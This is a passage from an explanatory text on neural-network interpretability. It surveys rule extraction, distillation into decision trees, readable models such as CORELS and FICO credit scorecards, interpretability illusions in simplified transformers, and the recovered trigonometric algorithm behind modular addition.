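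The extracted rules are more accurate than anything C4.5 learned from the data, but 3 to 4 points less accurate than the network. There are few rules, but those for NETtalk average 38 conditions each. Without the penalty, the promoter results were essentially the same, and the NETtalk rules were just as accurate but somewhat longer.

### Why rules sometimes beat their network

In the splice-junction experiment, the extracted rules classified slightly more new sequences correctly than the network did. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, which means that a network has learned chance patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Many small weights, each unimportant alone, can together make the network misclassify a new sequence, and extraction deletes most of these weights.

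They had good evidence for this. In earlier tests, the promoter rules had also been more accurate than the network they were extracted from, but the advantage disappeared once they trained the network in a way that reduced overfitting. They also ran a controlled test on 432 made-up figures described by features such as head shape and jacket colour. One of the concepts to learn was "exactly two of these six properties". They gave each network a deliberately damaged version of the correct rules, then trained it on increasing numbers of examples. In 12 of 13 set-ups, the extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed. In those cases the network had fitted its training examples perfectly and made errors only on the other figures.

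When extracted rules outperform the network they came from, that mostly shows the network could have been trained better. Extraction can remove noise, but it can't add knowledge that the network lacks.

### TREPAN: growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It queries the network without examining its internals and builds a decision tree from the outputs.

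An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows. With 303 patients, four yes/no questions in a row leave about 19 patients per branch, which is too few to choose a good fifth question. TREPAN can make up as many new patients as it needs, because the network will label them. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace the correct answers with the network's outputs.
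2. Generate further examples that resemble the training data and satisfy all the conditions on the way to the current branch, and label these with the network too.
3. Choose the question that best separates the labels, then try to improve it by extending it to an "at least M of N" question.
4. End a branch when nearly all the examples that reach it get the same label.
5. Otherwise, continue with the branch where a further question could raise fidelity the most, and stop when the tree reaches a size limit.

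To rank the branches in step 5, TREPAN calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at branch n and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A branch that receives 20% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.02. One that receives 5% of inputs with 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first. The formula puts detail where the tree and the network disagree most often, and neglects rare inputs even if the tree is wrong about all of them.

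Craven later compared TREPAN on six tasks with C4.5 and an improved version of ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with M-of-N questions directly from the data. The size columns give the average number of conditions in a tree.

| Task | Network | TREPAN tree | C4.5 tree | ID2-of-3 tree | TREPAN's fidelity | TREPAN's size | C4.5's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
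| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Politicians' party from their votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 29.7 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN tree comes within 0.9 to 3.3 points of the network on all six tasks and beats both trees learned from the data on five of them. It beats both by a statistically significant margin on protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults. On NETtalk the ID2-of-3 tree is better, but it contains 258 conditions. The promoter result is less impressive because the TREPAN tree gains only 2.4 points over the C4.5 tree and has 15 times as many conditions.

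Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had built to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The network correctly predicted the direction of the next day's change on 61.6% of days, TREPAN's tree on 60.6%, the better ID2-of-3 tree on 59.3% and the better C4.5 tree on 54.6%. The TREPAN tree had only five questions, while the trees trained on the data had between 53 and 103. With only 216 test days, none of the differences in accuracy are statistically significant.

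### NN2Rules: perfect fidelity at the price of length

The rules from both methods are approximations. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes an algorithm whose rules give the same output as the network on every possible input. The algorithm accepts only categorical inputs, so users must first sort numbers such as age into bands.

They illustrate it with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. After some simplification, it has two hidden units:

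n₁ = max(0, 3 × red + medium + big − 3)

n₂ = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

Each word counts as 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 otherwise, and the output is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Both units are 1 for a medium or big red tomato and 0 for a small red tomato or any yellow one, so the network outputs "ripe" only for medium and big red tomatoes. NN2Rules automates this reasoning. It works through the network layer by layer, splitting the inputs into cases in which every unit follows a linear formula, until each case has a definite output.

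Lal and Mithal applied it to networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The full list contains only rules for the answer "yes", and any input that matches none of them gets a "no". They also made a short list by keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Short list's accuracy | Short list's fidelity | Short list's fidelity on the network's errors |
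|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85.4% | 84.3% | 12,802 | 553 | 85.1% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 64.7% | 61.0% | 2,064 | 134 | 65.4% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 97.5% | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptability of a car | 96.2% | 93.4% | 182 | 163 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Someone could plausibly read the full list of rules for the car or nursery network and then discard the network. The income network has only nine hidden units, but its list has 12,802 rules, about one for every 8.5 possible inputs. Memorising every distinct high earner in the training data would take only 1,793 rules. The list is this long partly because every rule has to use the inputs in a fixed order, which often splits one natural rule into several, so a shorter exact list may well exist.

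Dropping 12,249 of the income rules changes the output for only 0.8% of the test cases. But the dropped rules describe how the network treats combinations of characteristics that never occurred in training. An auditor may care most about those combinations, because nobody has checked the network on them. Similarly, the short list for cars agrees with the network 94.5% of the time but reproduces only about half of the network's errors (last column).

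### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, as memory. A finite-state machine also reads one symbol at a time, but it is always in one of a fixed set of named states. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the machine to the other state, and each 0 leaves it where it is.

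C. Lee Giles and colleagues did much of the early work on extracting such machines. The usual method was to divide the space of possible network states into boxes, treat each box as one state of the machine and record, for each box, which box each symbol leads to next. This was feasible for the networks of the time, which had as few as eight numbers in their state. Cutting each number's range in half gives 2^8 = 256 boxes for eight numbers, but about 10^15 for 50.

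Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoided this explosion in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine from a teacher that answers two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the machine misclassifies.

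Running the network answers the first question. For the second, Weiss and colleagues kept a rough map of the network's states, starting with a single box. They compared the map with the machine that L* proposed, and whenever the two disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the machine was wrong, L* received the string as a counterexample and proposed a better machine. If the map was wrong, they split one of its boxes. The process ends when the map and the machine agree, or when time runs out. Agreement does not prove that the machine matches the network, because the map and the machine could both be wrong about the same string.

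On seven standard test languages, this method recovered the correct machine from every network in under two seconds. The researchers then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages and recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of them within 30 seconds. When they tried the older box method on some of these networks, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

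Extraction was more revealing when it exposed errors in networks that had fit their training data perfectly, cases that Weiss and colleagues call "annoyingly frequent". They trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it got all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples right. Within seconds, extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A search through random strings had found no such error after 400 seconds. Another network, trained on balanced brackets, got all of its about 44,600 training examples right but accepted a string with unbalanced brackets.

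The state machine extracted from the email network was useless as an explanation. It had 134 states when the extraction stalled, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. But the failed extraction still exposed a fault in the network that 2,000 test cases had missed.

### Why the field shrank

Many papers on rule extraction appeared in the 1990s. Research then declined and has revived only in recent years. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the decline may have followed a general loss of interest in neural networks.

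When neural networks became popular again, they were much larger, and the old methods did not suit them. Most of the methods in the review are for networks with at most three hidden layers. Searching for rules unit by unit takes too long in bigger networks. Networks also tend to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, so a correct rule for a single unit can still mean nothing to a reader. Craven had already raised this problem in 1996.

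El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that methods that only query the network are the most suitable for deep networks, though they warn that the resulting surrogates are approximations. These methods do not describe what happens inside the network.

### Whether the network had been needed

In the experiments with finite-state machines, the researchers did not need the network to find the rules, because they had generated its training data from a language whose rules they already knew. Successful extraction only recovered those rules. For splice junctions, the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 did as well without a network.

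Craven's results on six tasks are better evidence for training a network first, since the TREPAN tree usually beat trees learned directly from the data, by at least 7 points on heart disease. However, he chose these tasks because networks did better than trees on them, so they cannot show how often training a network first helps. Trees are also only one kind of readable model. His thesis includes a method for learning small weighted sums directly from data, intended for problems that suit neural networks.

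The sizes of Craven's networks are also a clue. He used cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out parts of the training data) to choose the number of hidden units, and zero was one of the options. A network without hidden units is a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that ProPublica fitted to the COMPAS scores. The thesis gives only average sizes, but these are enough to work out how often cross-validation chose zero.

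In the promoter task, each of the 57 DNA letters takes four inputs, so the networks have 228 inputs and one output. A network with h hidden units therefore has 229 + h units. It has 230h + 1 adjustable numbers (weights and thresholds), except that it has 229 if h is zero. The average of 238.5 units implies an average of 9.5 hidden units, for which the formula gives 2,186 adjustable numbers, but Craven reports an average of 2,277.2. Each network without hidden units has 228 more adjustable numbers than the formula gives, which raises the average over ten networks by 22.8. The difference of 91.2 is four times that, so four of the ten networks had no hidden units.

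The same calculation gives four runs out of ten for heart disease. In those runs, TREPAN translated a linear model into a tree, although Guidotti and colleagues already count linear models as readable. The network may beat trees on heart disease largely because weighted sums suit the data better.

A network can add labels for cases that nobody has collected. When Craven restricted TREPAN to the training examples, with the network's labels but no generated cases, its trees matched the network less well on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. The restriction made little difference for protein-coding DNA and voting records. For telephone faults, the restricted version did better because many features in those data depend on one another and the generated cases did not reflect this.

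The network was most necessary in an elevator-control task, where nobody had a list of correct decisions from which to train a tree directly. Researchers had trained a network by trial and error, over 60,000 simulated hours, to decide when each of four elevators should stop, and it outperformed the best hand-written controllers. TREPAN extracted a tree with four questions that made the same decision as the network about 90% of the time. Most disagreements occurred when the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were almost equal. But Craven collected these decisions while the network was running the elevators. A tree running them would sometimes act differently and end up in situations the network never reached, so 90% agreement does not establish that the tree could replace the network.

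## Experiments on training readable models to replace networks

TREPAN's trees learn from the class that a network chooses for each example. Most networks also give a probability for every other class, and a copy can learn much more if it is trained on these probabilities too. Distillation, which trains a copy (the student) to imitate the original network (the teacher), usually uses them. The student may be another network or a model that people can read.

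### What graded outputs add to labels

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described the standard method. A classifier computes a raw score z_i for each class i and then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose that, for a photograph of a BMW, a network gives "car" a score of 10, "garbage truck" 4 and "carrot" −2. The probabilities are then:

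| Temperature | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

The label for a photograph of a BMW is just "car", but the teacher's output probabilities also show that a BMW resembles a garbage truck far more than a carrot. These small probabilities have almost no effect on training at a temperature of 1, so the teacher and student both use a higher temperature while the student learns.

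Training adjusts the student to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α × L_labels + (1 − α) × L_teacher

L_labels = −Σ_j y_j log q_j

L_teacher = −T² Σ_j p_j log q_j

Here y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_j is the teacher's probability at temperature T. The student's probability q_j is at temperature 1 in L_labels and at temperature T in L_teacher. L_teacher is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² keeps the teacher's outputs from counting for too little when the temperature is high.

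Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained on the large network's outputs. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and most of its errors came from its bias for "3", a single number that was too low. After they raised that number, using the test set to choose the new value, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

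### A decision tree for handwritten digits

The student in those experiments was as unreadable as its teacher. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used the same idea to train a tree. At each branching point, the tree multiplies the pixels by a learned pattern of weights, called a filter, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of going right. Each endpoint has a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits. If P_ℓ is the probability of reaching endpoint ℓ, Q_ℓk the probability it gives to digit k and T_k the target probability, training aims to reduce

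L = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓk

(The formula in the paper has an extra logarithm around the sum, which would be undefined because the sum is negative, so the version here follows the description in words.) The targets were a mixture of the correct labels and the network's outputs.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree | Same kind of tree trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
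| Capital letters, described by simple measurements | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Outcome of Connect4 games | not given | 80.60% | 78.63% |

Distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on digits, but only a sixth of it on letters. The distilled tree still misclassifies 3.24% of digits, about four times the network's 0.79%. Frosst and Hinton do not report the tree's fidelity to the network, but these error rates mean the two must disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the digits.

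A person can explain one classification by looking at the filters along one path through the tree. One filter near the bottom separates 3 from 8 by checking the two places where extra ink would close the 3. That filter is readable, but the digit tree has eight levels and therefore 255 filters of 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights. Someone can follow a single decision without understanding the whole tree. Frosst and Hinton also say that the tree works in a completely different way from the network, so its filters don't show the steps the network takes.

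### VIPER: trees that engineers can verify and run

Craven's elevator tree matched its network on about 90% of decisions, but only in situations that arose while the network was in control. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this problem directly. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. Let the network play and record its move in each situation.
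2. Train a decision tree on these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the others, train a new tree and repeat.

VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would lose a lot of reward. The weight is the total reward the network predicts from its own play minus the total it predicts after the worst available move. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

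A small example in the paper shows why plain fidelity is a poor measure here. A player moves along a line of positions, where a side exit near the left end gives a reward of T and the right end gives a slightly smaller one. Always moving left differs from the best strategy only at the exit but earns nothing, while always moving right differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. An earlier method that weights all situations equally needed 7,967 nodes to match this result. The network played from images of the screen, while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. The tree therefore replaced the network in choosing moves but not in interpreting the images.

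Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on a simpler Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the floor. VIPER turned it into a tree with 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in tests. Because the ball's movement and the tree's decisions both follow linear rules, the researchers could write "the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps" as a logical formula and give it to an automatic checker. The checker found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found the branch responsible and added one node that chose a safer move. The checker then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, assuming that the ball has a minimum vertical speed and starts in the upper half of the screen.

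The original network did not fail on the counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed elsewhere. Verification was much slower for networks than for trees. In the Atari game, they measured how far the inputs could change before the chosen move changed. This took less than three seconds per situation for the tree. For a network, a leading verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

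It may still be practical to prove things about a tree that is too large for people to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the rules behind a VIPER tree's move can always be listed, but people cannot work through a deep tree. VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and that tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

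All these methods only query the teacher network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal structure to extract a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. It works if the network's activations linearly represent the partial paths through the tree. In such cases, training a network first can make it easier to find a readable model, a possibility the general hardness results left open.

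### Readable models trained without a network

CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, learns a short list of if-then rules directly from data. It looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.005, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. The search is computationally hard in general, but CORELS rules out most of the possible lists without examining them. On the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, it found a list that is provably the best by this measure in under a minute. Rudin prints it in full:

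- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, over ten rounds of testing on held-out data. Results varied between rounds by more than this difference, so the two are about equally accurate. Like COMPAS, the rules had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones, although none of them uses race.

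This is good evidence that courts in Broward County do not need a secret formula to predict arrests. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on data from the same county where it was tested.

A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO came closer to testing the dilemma, because the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. The data covered about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 features per application, and entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

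*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which converts each feature into risk points, adds the points within groups of related features and then combines the group scores. One feature is an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, on which a higher number means lower risk. Everyone with a known estimate starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. An applicant with an estimate of 72 therefore gets −1.094 + 0.768 + 0.595 = 0.269 points, and one with 33 gets 1.799. Because the additions are never negative, a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk. However, the points do not show how the outside estimate was made.

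The model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the original entry in FICO's contest, was right in 73.8% of cases. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was 0.806. Rudin writes that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data. *An Interpretable Model* attributes the lack of an accuracy gap to the 23 features, which were already meaningful, so no algorithm had to construct useful features first. The entry won a recognition award. FICO scored the overall winner on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist and how quickly one could work with them.

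In other tables, readable models do score slightly worse. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of black box, one of them a neural network, on 13 real datasets. They also turned explanations of these models into predictors. A method such as SHAP can provide a curve for each feature showing how its value changes the prediction. To predict a new case, the researchers read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. They also trained an additive model, which has the same form, directly on the data. The scores below are averages for the datasets with yes/no outcomes.

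| Predictor | AUC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 | 10.5% |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 | 11.7% |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 | 15.5% |

The additive model misranks about a fifth more pairs than the average black box. The gap is probably larger against the best black box on each dataset, since the 0.917 average includes the weaker ones. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A sum of separate curves for each feature cannot represent these, although a readable model with a few two-feature terms might close some of the gap.

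The additive model is also slightly more accurate than anything rebuilt from the explanations, so someone who would accept such an explanation as a replacement for the black box had no need to train the black box. Selbæk and Hammer prove a version of this for independent features. In that case, adding up the partial dependence plots, a standard type of curve, gives the best possible additive summary of the model, which leaves out exactly the interactions.

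### Why accurate readable models may be common

Rudin's explanation for such results is the Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models, which one can write as

R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε},

where ε is a small tolerance. A large and varied set probably contains functions that simpler ones can approximate closely, and some of these simpler functions will be accurate enough to belong to the set too. Rudin suspects that large sets are common because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. She does not claim that every dataset has an accurate readable model.

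The argument is most convincing for noisy outcomes and small datasets. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 70%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so many models are effectively tied. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, where the network is 99.21% accurate, chance moves it by only about 0.2 points. The distilled tree is 2.45 points behind, so it is clearly outside any reasonable Rashomon set. The letters task uses a table of numbers, yet the tree is 15 points behind. A different type of readable model might do better there, but there is no guarantee that one exists when the table's columns aren't meaningful.

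A readable model from the set can replace the network without explaining it. Two models that are each right 73.8% of the time on yes/no questions can still disagree on up to 52.4% of cases. A bank that switched from one to the other could keep the same accuracy while changing the outcome for half its applicants.

For images, Rudin points to prototype networks. These learn typical parts of each class from the training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and classify a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to those parts. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they came from. The weighted sum is easy to read and is part of the actual calculation. But the prototype layer sits at the end of a deep network, and a person who sees that two heads count as similar still does not know how the earlier layers measured the similarity. These models are therefore evidence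 that making the final step readable reduces accuracy little. The soft decision tree has no such layers beneath it, so it better indicates how much accuracy is lost when the whole model is readable.

The argument is harder to apply to language because words, unlike the columns of a table, don't each have a fixed meaning. A word's contribution depends on the words around it. For example, "not bad" is mild praise, but an additive model would add up the effects of two negative words. Language also lacks Rudin's sign of a large Rashomon set, which is that very different algorithms perform about equally well. Transformers (the networks behind current chatbots) far outperform trees and additive models at general language tasks. A readable equivalent could still exist. Some researchers try to make transformers themselves easier to read by forcing most of their weights to zero, but the result is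 still a neural network and far more complex than a list of rules.

### Students that do not match their teachers

A readable student might fail to match its teacher because it is too small or has the wrong form. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether those are the only obstacles by using students with the same architecture as their teachers. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs.

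With a small network and many images of handwritten characters, teacher and student agreed on more than 99% of test images. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One type of network agreed with a student with the same architecture on only 77% of test images. When the teacher was a group of five networks and the student a single one, the best of many training methods reached 86% agreement. Students also matched their teachers poorly on a larger image collection and on film reviews.

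Training on more images did not solve the problem. It raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the test set but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. Increasing the number of passes through the data from 300 to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly, since it would have done so with the teacher's own weights. Training found a near-perfect match when the student started 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's, but not when it started 25% of the way. The mismatch therefore came mainly from the training procedure.

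Students with the same architecture as a single teacher network were sometimes more accurate than the teacher, and their accuracy fell as their fidelity to it rose. Zhou described the same conflict between fidelity and accuracy for extracted rules. When the teacher was a group of networks and much more accurate than a single one, higher fidelity usually helped. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that higher fidelity also goes with larger gains in accuracy when training data are scarce, though fidelity still never reaches 100%.

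Stanton and colleagues also compared the original teacher with students trained on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Most of the agreement therefore came from student and teacher being right about the same images, rather than from the student learning anything specific to its teacher.

### Simplified models on new inputs

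Researchers can also keep the original network and simplify only one part of it, which should preserve more of its behaviour. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier symbol matters at the current position. It computes a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, compares it with a similar list for each earlier position, called a key, and gives the best matches the most influence.

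The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. They then compressed the queries and keys in the second layer to four dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. Researchers often inspect compressed versions like this to work out what a network is doing.

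The simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The compression seems to preserve coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that matter for unfamiliar strings.

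A different simplification, which made the second layer attend only to the single best match, failed in the opposite direction. It agreed with the original on familiar and new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeply nested strings.

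The problem also appeared in transformers trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code. The researchers tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest differences came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one part of the attention mechanism reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for an unfamiliar language. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, and more deeply nested Java produced no clear gap. The models were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the results do not show how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

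### Safety claims based on a copy

The bound for the bank's surrogate applies to these copies too. The best agreement Stanton and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-100 was 86%. At that level, even if the copy never broke a safety rule, the network could still break it on up to 14% of inputs. Higher agreement can also be less informative than it looks, because two unrelated models that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of cases, even if they share no errors. An auditor who wants to know about one network's particular faults should therefore compare the copy with the network on the cases the network gets wrong, and check whether copies of other networks match it just as well.

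In the simplified Pong, the proof about the repaired tree guarantees that the player never loses under the stated assumptions, provided that the tree controls the paddle instead of the network it copies. The guarantee holds even where the network would have acted differently, but it does not cover games that the network plays. If the network had stayed in control, the flaw that the checker found in the tree before the repair would have been a false alarm, because the network handled that case correctly.

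Claims about new situations are weaker still, because the agreement was measured in familiar ones. In the bracket experiment, an auditor would have seen almost no disagreement until the patterns changed. The compressed model then underestimated the network's abilities, which would be a serious error if the safety claim was that the network cannot do something. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to more varied data would help in some cases. But they warn that a network may represent a feature only weakly and still depend on it for rare inputs, and a method that keeps the strongest patterns can discard such a feature even when the data includes examples of it.

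## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered in full

A distilled tree imitates a network's outputs without following the network's steps. Researchers have come closest to recovering all of those steps in very small networks that do one well-defined task. These networks are therefore the most direct test of whether a full explanation makes a network unnecessary.

### Addition on a circle

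*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The transformer had one attention layer followed by 512 neurons and was trained on 30% of the questions.

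It learned to treat numbers as angles. If 113 marks are evenly spaced around a circle, adding a number means moving that many marks along, and passing the starting point subtracts 113 automatically. The network's algorithm has four steps, in which w_k stands for 2πk/113:

1. Turn a into the angle α = w_k a, stored as cos α and sin α, and turn b into the angle β = w_k b in the same way.
2. Multiply these to get the angle of the sum:
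   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)). With γ for w_k c, this is
   cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ
4. Add up the results for several values of k and choose the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single value of k would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

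The researchers noticed waves with these frequencies throughout the weights and activations. They then tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network's computation or replacing them with formulas, and measuring the loss. The loss before these changes was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
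| Keep only the key-frequency parts of the output scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove from the neurons' activations the ten directions that carry the key frequencies | 5.27 |

A loss of 5.27 is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability, so the network depends almost entirely on the five frequencies.

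The explanation is incomplete. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the output scores, and a single-frequency formula does not fit 79 of the neurons well. Replacing the real scores with the sum of cosines lowers the loss, so the remaining 5% does not help with the task, although the network does compute it. Some of Towell and Shavlik's rules also did better than the networks they described.

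The formula gives the correct answer the highest score on all 12,769 questions, whatever positive weights the five cosines have. This is because 113 is prime, so k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113 only if a + b − c is. The formula can therefore replace the network, though there was no need to train the network in the first place, because the ordinary code (a + b) % 113 does the same job. The researchers knew this before they started, and it helped them recognise what they found.

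Recovering the algorithm gave Nanda and colleagues an insight into training. The network soon got every training question right but began to answer new questions correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. By tracking the key frequencies, the researchers found that the circular algorithm had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400, while the test results showed no improvement. However, they could track the right frequencies only because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will come.

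### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks have since turned out to use the same trigonometry. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that many networks do modular addition in other ways.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. Ordinary one-layer transformers often used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs equal weight, the network they examined used a different algorithm, the pizza. It also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 8 + 8 all give 4, and their midpoints all lie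 on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

The two methods give each answer c a different score:

clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

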